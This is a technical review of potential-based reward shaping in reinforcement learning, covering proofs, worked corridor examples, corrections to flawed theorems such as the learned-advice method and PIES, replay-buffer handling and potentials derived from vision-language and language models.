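A shaped agent whose critic estimates V̂ computes the same TD error as an unshaped agent whose critic estimates V̂ + Φ, so shaping is equivalent to adding Φ to the critic's starting values. While V̂ is still close to 0 everywhere, the potential guides the policy. Once the critic has learned V − Φ, where V is the value function under the original reward, the potential cancels out of the TD error.

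PPO usually lies between these two cases. It blends estimates over different numbers of moves, with a setting λ that ranges from 0, for one move, to 1, for the full return. The potential then contributes

−Φ(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(s₁) + γλΦ(s₂) + (γλ)²Φ(s₃) + …]

where s₀ is the state in which the agent chose the action. At λ = 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every action. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, the next state's potential has a weight of about 0.05, and all the later states together have 0.78. An early PPO agent therefore responds mostly to where an action leads over the next few dozen moves, and much less to the immediate change in potential.

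### Evidence that shaping saves time

Ng and colleagues (1999) compared grid-world agents trained with no shaping, with a potential Φ that estimated V∗ from the distance to the goal, and with half of Φ. Both potentials sped up learning, even though half of Φ was a poor estimate of V∗. Shaping with half of Φ corresponds to starting the value table halfway between 0 and the estimate.

To explain such results, Laud and DeJong (2003) proposed in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* that shaping works by shortening the reward horizon, the number of decisions an agent has to look ahead to identify the best first action from the rewards. Their formal definition also limits how much chance can obscure the difference between the best plan and the alternatives. In the original corridor, an agent in cell 0 has to look three moves ahead to see any reward. The potentials 0,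 3 and 6 shorten the horizon to 1.

In each new state, their algorithm tries every plan as long as the horizon, enough times to identify the best one, then fixes that plan's first action and moves on. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the horizon, because each extra move multiplies the number of plans. With two actions and no randomness, there are 2 plans for a horizon of 1 and 32,768 for a horizon of 15. The bound on episodes doesn't depend on the total number of states, only on the size of what they call the critical region, roughly the states that a near-optimal policy is likely to visit.

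To test the idea on ordinary Q-learning, they trained a simulated two-legged walker in episodes of about 30 actions. They gave it a successful shaping reward either after every action or as an average after every 5 or 15 actions. The table shows how many episodes passed before the walker averaged 11 metres, over ten runs of each version.

| Shaping reward | Episodes to reach 11 metres |
|---|---|
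| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Learning was clearly faster with earlier feedback, but the delay was not the only difference. The researchers gave the average shaping reward for each interval instead of the sum, so the walker with a delay of 5 actions received only about a fifth as much in total. Laud reported in his 2004 thesis that shorter horizons also sped up learning in a grid world with random outcomes.

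Littman (2022) also recommends a short horizon and a large action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the others. Potential-based shaping can't widen this gap, because it leaves the differences between action values unchanged. A designer who wants to widen it has to give up the general guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove that their shaping method reduces the experience an agent needs to learn. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with an extra bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The designer supplies a rough estimate Ṽ of the optimal values V∗, with a factor β large enough that V∗ never exceeds βṼ. The algorithm uses this estimate to scale the exploration bonuses, so it explores unpromising states less, and caps its own value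 estimates at βṼ. Neither step adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, so the method is not purely potential-based. The agent can still approach optimal performance because the bonuses shrink as it gains experience.

They measure performance by regret, the total return the agent loses during training compared with an optimal policy. Ordinary UCBVI has a regret bound that grows with the number of states and with the square root of the number of episodes. In the new bound, this term covers only the states that cannot be ruled out using Ṽ, and the regret from ruling out the others grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. For example, in a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a good estimate can rule out the half that leads away from the goal. A vague estimate needs a large β and rules out little. The theorem explains precisely why prior knowledge reduces exploration, but it does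 not show that adding a potential to an ordinary algorithm would reduce it as much.

### Robots and continuous control

Many early tests used grid worlds or other small problems. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tried potentials on a simulated MIT Humanoid, with a policy controlling ten leg joints. The basic reward was for running and turning at the commanded speeds, with penalties for jerky or excessive effort. The researchers added three common hints, which were to keep the body upright, its height at 0.6 metres and the legs symmetrical. They gave these hints either directly, as a reward at every step, or as potentials, which rewarded the robot only when it improved.

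They trained each version ten times with PPO and compared the results on the basic reward alone. The potentials made learning only slightly faster and the final return slightly higher, but had a more noticeable effect on the variance between runs, which was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with no hints.

The potentials were also much easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each hint from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value, performance changed far less with potentials than with direct rewards. Heavily weighted direct rewards led the robot to satisfy the hints at the expense of running. Rewarding an upright body was especially harmful, since a running body sways and leans into turns. With direct rewards at their normal weights, the robot's average height was 0.596 metres, almost exactly the suggested height, compared with 0.639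 metres with potentials.

These potentials were not fully guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, because the researchers did not discount them. Discounting them had made learning unstable, so the researchers used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and kept γ = 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm. This adds 0.01Φ(s′) per step to the correct form, which is the direct reward at a hundredth of its weight. Even at ten times the normal weight, the added term is only a tenth of the normal direct reward, which may partly explain the robustness.

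The small gain in learning speed is less surprising because the basic reward already gave the robot feedback at every step on how fast it was moving. There was no long search for a first success for a potential to shorten. Results from one robot with carefully tuned rewards do not establish how much potentials would help in a task with sparse rewards.

More recent work has found larger benefits in continuous control. In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) study robots that lack a sensor available when someone else recorded the training data. In one example, a one-legged hopping robot that could not measure its thigh joint angle, trained without shaping, reached less than half the performance of a robot with all its sensors.

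The recordings can mislead such a robot. If the original controller chose its actions using the thigh angle, an action may look good in the data only because the controller took it at the right moments. Juliani and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound on V∗ rather than trying to estimate it exactly. For each state, they weight the recorded result of an action by how often the controller took that action, and assume the best possible reward and next state for the remaining share. They use this bound as a potential.

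In a table that started at 0, such a potential would act as optimistic starting values of the kind that avoid an exponential search in deterministic environments. But continuous tasks have too many states and actions to calculate it exactly, so the researchers replace some of the maximums with averages over the recorded actions and with estimates of nearby states. The learned potential may therefore fall below V∗ in places, which can slow learning.

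They trained the robots with Soft Actor-Critic, whose critic bootstraps, so the potential does not simply cancel. They report that, on simulated locomotion and hand-manipulation tasks with missing sensors, their agents consistently outperformed both unshaped agents and agents whose shaping came from the same kind of data but did not account for the hidden information. The comparison between the shaped agents suggests that much of the benefit came from the quality of the potential, not just from having one.

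## Advice about actions and potentials that change over time

A designer often knows which action to take in a state without knowing how good the state is. A potential over states can express advice such as "go right" only indirectly, by giving the cell on the right a higher potential. In *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore defined the potential over state-action pairs, Φ(s, a), and described two ways to turn it into a shaping reward: look-ahead advice and look-back advice.

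### Look-ahead advice

In look-ahead advice, the shaping reward for taking action a in state s is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next, in s′. A program can therefore compute F only after the agent has chosen its next action.

The discounted shaping rewards telescope as before, but what remains is −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action as well as the first state. The action values in the shaped task are

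Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

A potential over states lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so their order stays the same. A potential over actions lowers them by different amounts, so to recover the original order, the agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

Suppose an agent chooses between two exits that end the episode and give rewards of 10 and 8. The designer correctly advises the first exit by giving it a potential of 5 and the second a potential of 0. No action follows either exit, so the shaping rewards are −5 and 0.

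| Exit | Task reward | Φ | Learned value Q′ | Q′ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Second | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

An agent that chooses by Q′ alone takes the second exit, so good advice has led it to the worse choice. It takes the better exit if it adds Φ back to Q′ before choosing.

Adding Φ to the learned values is also how the advice helps the agent. Before the agent has learned anything, its table contains only zeros, and Q′ + Φ is higher by 5 for the first exit. As with potentials over states, the effect is the same as starting an unshaped agent's table at the potential. If the designer could set Φ equal to Q∗, every correct entry in the shaped table would be 0, so the agent would choose entirely by the potential and would have no preference between actions if Φ were not added.

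A Q-learning agent must also use the same a′ in the shaping reward and in its update, namely the action with the highest Q′ + Φ in the next state. Otherwise the potentials don't cancel.

### Look-back advice

Look-back advice compares the current pair with the previous one, so the program doesn't have to wait for the next action:

F = Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / γ

The discounted sum of these rewards from time t onwards is −Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / γ. It depends on what the agent did before reaching sₜ and is the same for every action the agent can take now, so the agent does not need to add anything back.

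One difficulty is that the reward for a move now depends on the previous move, which an ordinary table doesn't record, so each entry can only average over the ways of reaching the state. That average is the same for all actions if the agent follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, but a learning agent's policy changes. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) note in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that Wiewiora and colleagues gave a theory only for look-ahead advice.

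With look-back advice, no later action cancels the potential of an episode's last state-action pair. A designer therefore has to set that potential to 0, so the advice cannot guide the final action.

### Potentials that change with time

The other extension keeps the potential over states but lets its values change while the agent trains, for example because a program estimates them from the agent's experience. Let Φₜ be the potential at time t. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the optimal policies stay the same if the shaping reward for a move from s at time t to s′ at time t + 1 is

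F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The program evaluates the potential of each state at the time the agent is there. Along any path, the discounted sum is

[γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)] + γ[γΦ₂(s₂) − Φ₁(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ₃(s₃) − Φ₂(s₂)] + …

The agent gains γΦ₁(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses exactly the same amount when it leaves. After n moves, the sum is γⁿΦₙ(sₙ) − Φ₀(s₀). If γ is below 1 and all the potentials stay within one fixed bound, the first term shrinks to 0. Counting from time t instead of the start gives

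Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s)

This difference is the same for every action in s, so it does not change which action is best. The proof places no other condition on how the potential changes, so the potential does not have to converge.

It is easy to mistakenly evaluate both potentials at time t, which gives a shaping reward of γΦₜ(s′) − Φₜ(s). In the discounted return, the agent then gains γΦ₀(s₁) on arriving in s₁ and loses γΦ₁(s₁) on leaving it. The difference, γ[Φ₀(s₁) − Φ₁(s₁)], remains in the return, and every later state leaves a similar remainder that depends on the agent's route.

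Suppose the potential of cell 2 in the corridor is 5 at even times and 0 at odd times, and all other potentials are 0. An agent starts in cell 1 at time 0 and moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2. Under the faulty rule, each move to the right comes at an even time and gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while each move back gives 0. The discounted total is 4.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 23.68, compared with 4.5 + 9 = 13.5 for walking to the goal. The agent is in cell 2 only at odd times, when that cell's potential is 0, so under the correct rule moving back and forth earns nothing and walking to the goal earns 9, as in the original task.

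The same mistake can enter through a replay buffer, which stores past moves so the agent can learn from them again. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the program keeps the old potential for the departure state and uses a newer one for the arrival state, the terms no longer cancel. If it recomputes both terms of every stored move with the current potential, the result is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. The shaped task still changes each time the potential is revised, so the agent learns from a series of tasks, all with the same optimal policies.

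Bahrpeyma also limits what the theorem covers when the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored experience. The shaped reward then depends on more than the state and the time. A guarantee about the larger process that includes this information does not by itself imply that the original task's optimal policies are preserved.

### Learning with potentials that never settle

Laud argued in 2004 that an agent cannot converge until the potential does. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent received a reward of -1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. In one condition, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potential was between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, so the shaping on average rewarded moving away from the goal.

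Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, agents in both conditions learned the 41-step route, as did agents without shaping. The random potentials slowed the shaped agents down because they carried no useful information. These agents also could not have been equivalent to an unshaped agent with different starting values, because no set of starting values can account for later changes in the potential.

Devlin and Kudenko repeated the test in the coordination game, where two agents must choose the same action to get the highest reward. They biased one set of random potentials toward the state the agents reach when they fail to coordinate, giving that state a potential between 35 and 50 and all other states potentials between 0 and 15. The agents still never settled on failing to coordinate. They coordinated more often than agents without shaping, which did so in fewer than 10% of cases. The random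 potentials changed what the agents explored, which happened to improve coordination in this game.

### The missing end of the episode

Devlin and Kudenko's proof sums rewards over an infinite sequence, so it leaves out the potential of the final state, which stays in the sum when an episode ends. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) make this objection to several extensions of potential-based shaping, which cover only tasks that never end or that end in a fixed absorbing state.

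Changing potentials make the problem worse, because even a single goal can have different potentials at different times. Suppose the goal in the corridor has a potential of 0 up to time 3 and 20 from time 4 on, and all other potentials are 0. An agent that walks straight from cell 0 arrives at time 3 and earns 8.1. If it first bumps into the wall, it arrives at time 4 and earns 7.29 + 0.9⁴ × 20 = 20.41. The best policy in the shaped task is therefore to waste a move. This would also happen without discounting.

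The maze test could not reveal this. If the goal received a random potential like the other states, its average potential was the same no matter when the agent arrived. Grześ's rule of setting the potential to 0 at the end of an episode fixes the problem, and Bahrpeyma includes such a condition when he restates the theorem.

### A potential learned from any advice

In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues combined potentials that depend on actions with potentials that change over time to solve a problem with expert advice. Suppose an expert wants to encourage action a in state s and gives that pair a potential of 1, with 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, the shaping reward for following the advice is 0 − 1 = −1, unless the agent immediately repeats the same pair. The expert could offset this by raising the potentials of the pairs that follow, but would need to know where the action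 leads.

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted the expert to write down a reward for good actions, R†(s, a), and have a program find a potential whose shaping reward matches it. The potential has to satisfy

γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

which we can rearrange as

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for a policy's action values when the reward is −R†. The program can therefore learn Φ in the same way as any other table of action values, by using Sarsa with the expert's reward multiplied by −1. It does so while the agent learns the task, and the shaping reward uses the latest estimates:

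F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)

Once the potential Φ has settled for a fixed policy, the shaping reward F equals the expert's advice reward R† on average. For example, suppose the advice is a reward of 1 for each move to the right, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent always goes right. The potentials of "right" in cells 0, 1 and 2 settle at −2.71, −1.9 and −1. The shaping reward for the first move is then 0.9 × (−1.9) + 2.71 = 1, which matches the advice.

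Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the method also preserves the optimal policy without adding a potential back, as long as every potential starts at 0.

They tested it on a 20 by 20 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, where the expert rewarded every move right or down. Agents that received this reward directly got worse with training because they discovered loops that gave more reward than reaching the goal. Agents with the learned potential found the goal sooner than agents without advice.

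They also used the cart-pole balancing task, with episodes of up to 10,000 steps. The expert rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table gives the average number of steps near the end of training, over 50 runs of 100 episodes. The researchers tuned the discount factor for each method and also compared all methods at γ = 0.8.

| Shaping | Best γ | Steps at best γ | Steps at γ = 0.8 |
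|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added directly to the reward | 0.99 | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as a fixed potential | 0.99 | 8,618 | 80 |
| Fixed potential based on the pole's angle | 0.99 | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Potential learned from the advice | 0.4 | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The learned potential did best in both comparisons, but these results are little evidence of whether it preserves the optimal policy. With γ = 0.4, a penalty for dropping the pole ten steps later is discounted to about a ten-thousandth of its size, so the agent was mostly learning to follow the advice. The advice was good, and in cart-pole even a loop that collects the advice reward forever does no harm, since the aim is to keep the pole balanced.

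### Where the proof goes wrong

The method cannot, in general, both make F match R† and preserve the optimal policies. If F eventually equals R† on average, the agent ends up with the same incentives as if the designer had added R† directly, and Ng and colleagues had already shown that such additions can change which policies are optimal.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, located the error. Harutyunyan, one of the original researchers, was a co-author. The original proof adds up the shaping rewards from time 0 and correctly finds a total of −Φ₀(s₀, a₀). It then treats −Φ₀(s, a) as the shift in every action value. But an action value is the return from the moment the agent takes that action. If this happens at time t, the sum begins with

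[γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ, aₜ)] + …

and the total is −Φₜ(sₜ, aₜ). The correct shift is therefore the current potential, not the initial one:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

Starting every potential at 0 makes the shift zero only for the agent's first action. By the time the agent takes later actions, the program has changed Φ by different amounts for different actions. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem avoids this problem because Φₜ(s) is the same for every action in the state.

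The corridor with a bonus of 3 for each move to the right shows the effect. Suppose the expert gives this bonus as advice, and the agent moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 until Φ converges. The table shows the values of the agent's two actions in cell 2, assuming it continues back and forth if it moves left.

| Action in cell 2 | Original value | Φ | Shaped value Q′ | Q′ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
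| Right, into the goal | 10 | −3 | 13 | 10 |
| Left | 0 | −14.21 | 14.21 | 0 |

An agent that chooses actions by Q′ alone keeps shuttling, just as it did when the designer added the bonus directly. If it chooses by Q′ plus the current potential, it goes to the goal.

The discounted shaping rewards add up to 0 over the agent's lifetime. While the potentials are falling from 0, the agent loses more on arrival than it regains by leaving, and these early losses cancel the later bonuses. But by the time the agent reaches cell 2, the losses are in the past, and only the remaining bonuses affect its choice.

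The early losses may also explain why the method worked on the 20 by 20 grid, where the expert's reward applied even to moving right against the right-hand wall. With the researchers' settings (γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1 for Φ), the first such move, if followed by another, changes the potential from 0 to −0.1 and gives a shaping reward of −0.099 instead of 1. If the agent keeps pushing against the wall, the shaping reward turns positive only after about 95 repetitions, and the agent may well have tried something else by then.

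### Tests with bad advice

Behboudian and colleagues pointed out that the original experiments had used only helpful advice, and they built a small test with harmful advice. The agent moved on a 2 by 2 grid with γ = 0.3 and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The expert gave a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. Starting from a cell next to the goal, the agent can earn 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + … ≈ 1.10 by moving back and forth between that cell and the far corner, slightly more than the 1 for reaching the goal.

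Across 50 runs, agents using the original method failed to learn the optimal policy. Raising the initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 did not help, as we would expect if the shaped task itself favoured the wrong policy. Agents that added the current potential back learned the optimal policy.

The researchers then reversed the advice so that the expert rewarded moves toward the goal. The corrected agents still found the optimal policy, but more slowly than agents with no advice.

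A single update shows why. Suppose all values and potentials are 0, the learning rate for Φ is 0.1, and the agent follows good advice worth 1 without reaching the goal. The potential of the advised action falls to −0.1. Both potentials in the shaping reward were still 0, so the shaping reward is 0 and Q′ doesn't change. The sum Q′ + Φ is now −0.1 for the advised action and 0 for the others, so the agent prefers to ignore the advice next time.

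We can see the general pattern by writing P for Q′ + Φ, the quantity by which the corrected agent chooses. If the learning rates are η for Q′ and β for Φ, a move from one state to another with task reward r changes P(s, a) by

η[r + γP(s′, a′) − P(s, a)] + β[−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

The first term is the ordinary Sarsa update without shaping. The second contains all the direct influence of the advice. It starts as −βR†, which has the wrong sign because it penalizes advised actions, and it averages 0 once Φ has settled. The correction makes the method safe by removing the influence of the advice in the long run.

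### Biasing the choice instead of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and learns Φ separately from −R†, as before. The advice enters only when the agent chooses an action. Except when it explores at random, it takes the action with the highest

Qₜ(s, a) − ξₜΦₜ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. Φ is negative for advised actions, so subtracting it makes the agent more likely to choose them. Φ adds up all future advice rewards, not just the next one, so the agent's choices take into account the long-term consequences of the advice.

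With ξ = 1, the agent chooses by Q − Φ, and the flawed method's table contains the same quantity once its values have settled. But PIES keeps Q and Φ separate, so it can remove Φ. In cell 2 of the corridor, with the values in the table above, going right scores 10 + 3ξ and going left scores 14.21ξ, so the agent goes right once ξ falls below about 0.89. If episodes have a time limit and C is 50, the agent first does so in the seventh episode.

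In the 2 by 2 grid, agents using PIES learned the optimal policy despite the bad advice. Good advice made learning only slightly faster, because unshaped agents also needed only a few episodes. The advantage was clearer in the 20 by 20 grid (50 runs) and in a version of cart-pole with a 200-step limit (30 runs), where agents using PIES with good advice learned faster than both agents without advice and agents using the corrected potential.

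A potential-based reward can stay in place throughout training because it never favours a wrong policy, whereas PIES may favour one while ξ is above 0. The guarantee for PIES therefore depends on the agent having enough exploration and training time to recover after ξ reaches 0. Since Sarsa learns the values of the policy the agent follows, Q also has to adjust as the advice fades.

The designer has to decide how quickly the shaping should fade. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C for each task and reported the best. In the 2 by 2 grid, the best value was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice, the lowest and highest they tried. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot make that choice in advance. Forbes and colleagues make the related criticism that PIES preserves the optimal policy by removing the shaping for part of the training, so any safety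 gained by fading it sooner means losing some of its help.

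## Potentials learned during training

If a designer cannot rate the states of a task in advance, a program can estimate the ratings while the agent trains. The revised potential still gives each state one number, but the number for cell 2 of the corridor might be 6 after a thousand moves and 10 after two thousand. Under Devlin and Kudenko's theorem, the optimal policies stay the same if the program uses the potential each state had when the agent was there.

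Some potentials seem to change but are fixed for each state. Suppose the agent needs a key to enter G, and the designer adds 5 to the potential of every cell once the agent has the key. "Cell 1 with the key" and "cell 1 without the key" are different states, each with its own fixed potential. The 1999 theorem covers this case as long as the state includes what the agent has completed.

Bahrpeyma calls the change in cell 1 state-dependent variation and the change in cell 2 parametric revision. These categories are his own, from a 2026 review that is a single-author preprint, but the distinction matters in practice because the agent can learn the correct shaped values once under a fixed rule, while those values change each time the potential is revised. For example, the correct value of going right from cell 2 falls from 10 − 6 = 4 under the first potential to 10 − 10 = 0 under the second.

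### The agent's own values as a potential

The ideal potential is V∗, which the agent is already estimating as it learns. In 2010 Grześ and Kudenko learned values over a coarse version of the state space, alongside the agent's ordinary learning, and used them as the potential. For example, if a corridor of a hundred cells is grouped into ten blocks, the coarse table has only ten rows, so the effect of a reward at the far end spreads back to the values at the start sooner.

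In 2025, Adamczyk and colleagues introduced bootstrapped reward shaping, which doesn't need the coarse table. It uses the agent's current value estimate, multiplied by a constant, as the potential. They proved convergence for agents that store their value estimates in a table and reported faster training on Atari games.

To see where such a method leads, let V(s) be the highest entry in the agent's table for state s, and let the potential be kV(s), where k is a positive constant. The Q-learning update becomes

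Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ(1 + k)V(s′) − kV(s) − Q(s, a)]

If the table settles, the bracket averages 0 for every action. For the best action in each state, this means

(1 + k)V(s) = max over a of E[r + γ(1 + k)V(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation of the original task, with (1 + k)V in place of V∗. The agent's values therefore settle at V∗/(1 + k) and the potential at kV∗/(1 + k), which is half of V∗ when k is 1. The agent ranks the actions in the same order as in the original task.

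The table may not converge, though, because the potential changes with the values it is supposed to guide. In cell 2, with k = 1 and a learning rate of 1, the first success raises the entry for "right" from 0 to 10. On the second success, the cell's potential of 10 is subtracted from the reward when the agent leaves, and the entry drops back to 0. It then alternates between 10 and 0 forever. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry approaches the correct value, 5.

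The usual convergence proof for Q-learning requires each update to shrink the largest difference between any two tables. The update above can multiply that difference by as much as γ(1 + k) + k, so the proof applies only if k is below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), or about 0.05 when γ is 0.9. Larger values of k can work, as in cell 2 with the lower learning rate, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The potential also contains no knowledge that the agent lacks. If every value starts at 0 and only the goal gives a reward, the potential is 0 everywhere until the first success, so it does not shorten the search. After that, it makes the agent learn faster from what it has found. For the action with the highest entry in a state, V(s) equals that entry, so the update matches an unshaped one with learning rate η(1 + k), apart from the scale of the values. When the values are stored in a table, a designer could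 get much of the same effect by raising the learning rate.

### Moves stored under an old potential

A program that learns from a replay buffer of past moves needs a rule for handling the shaping rewards it stored before the potential changed.

Suppose the agent stored three moves when cells 1 and 2 had potentials of 3 and 6, and the program has since raised cell 2's potential to 10. The table shows the total reward, R + F, for each move under two ways of updating the buffer, and what the agent would earn from cell 1 if these rewards were permanent.

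| | As stored | Both terms updated | Only the arrival term updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 2.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 → 1 | −3.3 | −7.3 | −3.3 |
| 2 → G | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Walking to G from cell 1 | 6 | 6 | 9.6 |
| Shuttling forever from cell 1 | −3 | −3 | 15.95 |

If the program updates both terms, walking to G beats shuttling by 9, as in the original task. If it updates only the arrival term, the agent gains 0.9 × 10 for entering cell 2 but loses only 6 for leaving it. Each visit then adds 3.6 more than it should, and shuttling becomes the best policy.

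Keeping the old rewards in the buffer can cause the same error. Suppose the agent moves from 1 to 2 again after the revision, and the program stores this move with a reward of 6. The buffer still contains the old move from 2 to 1, with a reward of −3.3 (last column). Devlin and Kudenko's theorem does not help, because it applies to rewards added up in the order the agent received them. A learner that samples from a buffer combines moves from different times in its value estimates, so it can pair an arrival under one potential with a departure under another.

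Even after a full update, the agent's value estimates are out of date. Its entries for cell 2 are 4 too high under the new potential, so a move into cell 2 looks 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 better than it should. This error is the same size as before, but it now disappears as the agent relearns the values of cell 2.

The temporary error is also how a revision guides the agent. If the program subtracted 4 from every entry for cell 2 when it revised the potential, it would remove both the error and the new potential's effect, because the sum of each entry and the potential would not change. A revision therefore works like raising an unshaped agent's starting values again mid-training. If revisions come faster than the agent can relearn, its estimates never catch up. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between revision speed and the learner's stability as unresolved.

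### Comparing pictures with a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko (2026) update both terms for the whole buffer. Their method learns a potential from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. They tested it on a simulated robot arm in four tabletop tasks from Meta-World and three tasks from Franka Kitchen, a cluttered kitchen scene. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step on which the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise.

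The agent first explores without guidance while the program saves images. The program then sends random pairs of these images to the vision-language model, each with a short description of the goal. The model describes what the two images have in common and how they differ, then chooses the one closer to the goal or gives no preference.

A separate network learns to assign each image a score that predicts these choices. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring an image with score x over one with score y is eˣ/(eˣ + eʸ), so an image that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. The program maps the scores to a potential between 0 and 0.9, updates the buffer, trains the agent for a while and then collects another 20 comparisons.

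The researchers used small models, with 16 billion parameters for the tabletop tasks and 8 billion for the kitchen. To measure the models' accuracy, they took 100 images from each task and tested every pair in both orders. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. The table compares using the learned scores as a potential with adding them directly to the reward, as the researchers did in their adaptation of an earlier method, RL-VLM-F. Both columns are relative to training on the task reward alone, with five runs per condition.

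| Task | Correct choices | Scores as a potential | Scores added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster | Faster |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Button press | 59.4% | Faster | Interfered with learning |
| Window open | 54.7% | Faster | Faster |
| Door open | 48.5% | Slightly faster | Fell below the task reward alone |
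| Drawer open | 47.7% | Slightly faster | Fell below the task reward alone |

In the tabletop tasks, the larger model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. This bias is less harmful than one would expect from the accuracy figures. If the model always chose the second image, its choices across random pairs would contradict each other, and the network would learn nearly equal scores for all images. The potential would then be almost flat and have little influence on the agent.

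In a further test on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the true distances and gave a fixed share of wrong answers. They ran each level of accuracy 20 times. Agents learned clearly faster when at least 60% of the answers were correct. When every answer was wrong, agents tended to learn more slowly at first than agents without shaping, but they still learned the task and eventually outperformed the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential may have made exploration more efficient. If so, some of the benefit in the other tasks may also have come from something other than the accuracy of the model's answers.

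The claim of policy invariance is well supported here. The images come from a fixed camera, so the potential depends on the state, and the program updates both terms together. The one condition to check is the final potential. Episodes end after 500 or 280 steps, not when the robot succeeds, so setting that potential to 0 is correct only if the learner treats the time limit as a true end.

### Subgoals scored by a language model

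*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model to write a list of subgoals and score, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential Φ(s, g) is the score for state s and subgoal g, multiplied by a constant c. The language model doesn't change during training, so Φ is a fixed function whose input changes.

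They argue that the shaping cannot change the optimal policy, however wrong the scores are. Their proof applies the 1999 theorem to pairs of a state and a subgoal. For that proof to work, the shaping reward would have to be γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), where g′ is the subgoal after the move. But their algorithm uses

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

with the old subgoal in both terms. When the agent completes g, it gains γΦ(s′, g) on arrival but loses only γΦ(s′, g′) when it leaves. A completed subgoal should score close to 1 and a new one may score close to 0, so the agent keeps a bonus of up to γc.

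In the corridor, suppose the agent starts in cell 1 and the language model wrongly plans to visit cell 0 before going to G. The first subgoal scores 1 in cell 0 and 0 elsewhere, and the second scores 0 until the episode ends. Walking straight to G is worth 9, while going to cell 0 first is worth 0.9c + 7.29, which is more than 9 if c is above 1.9. If the goal were worth 1 instead of 10, a c of 0.2 would be enough. With g′ in the first term, the detour would earn no bonus and be worth 7.29.

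Hounwanou and colleagues also checked their result numerically by testing four potentials over the states of a three-state task. The original policy remained optimal under all four, but no subgoal changes in this task, so the check could not reveal the error.

A second problem is that they did not set the terminal state's potential to 0. They report that a potential of 1 in every state lowers the optimal value from 0.90 to 0.71. It should fall to −0.10, and the difference of 0.81 is the terminal state's discounted potential. With a terminal potential of −2 and 0 elsewhere, finishing would be worth −0.72 and moving back and forth between the other two states −0.47, so the agent would do better by not finishing. The language model's scores are never negative, but a high score in a state where the agent has permanently failed could do similar harm.

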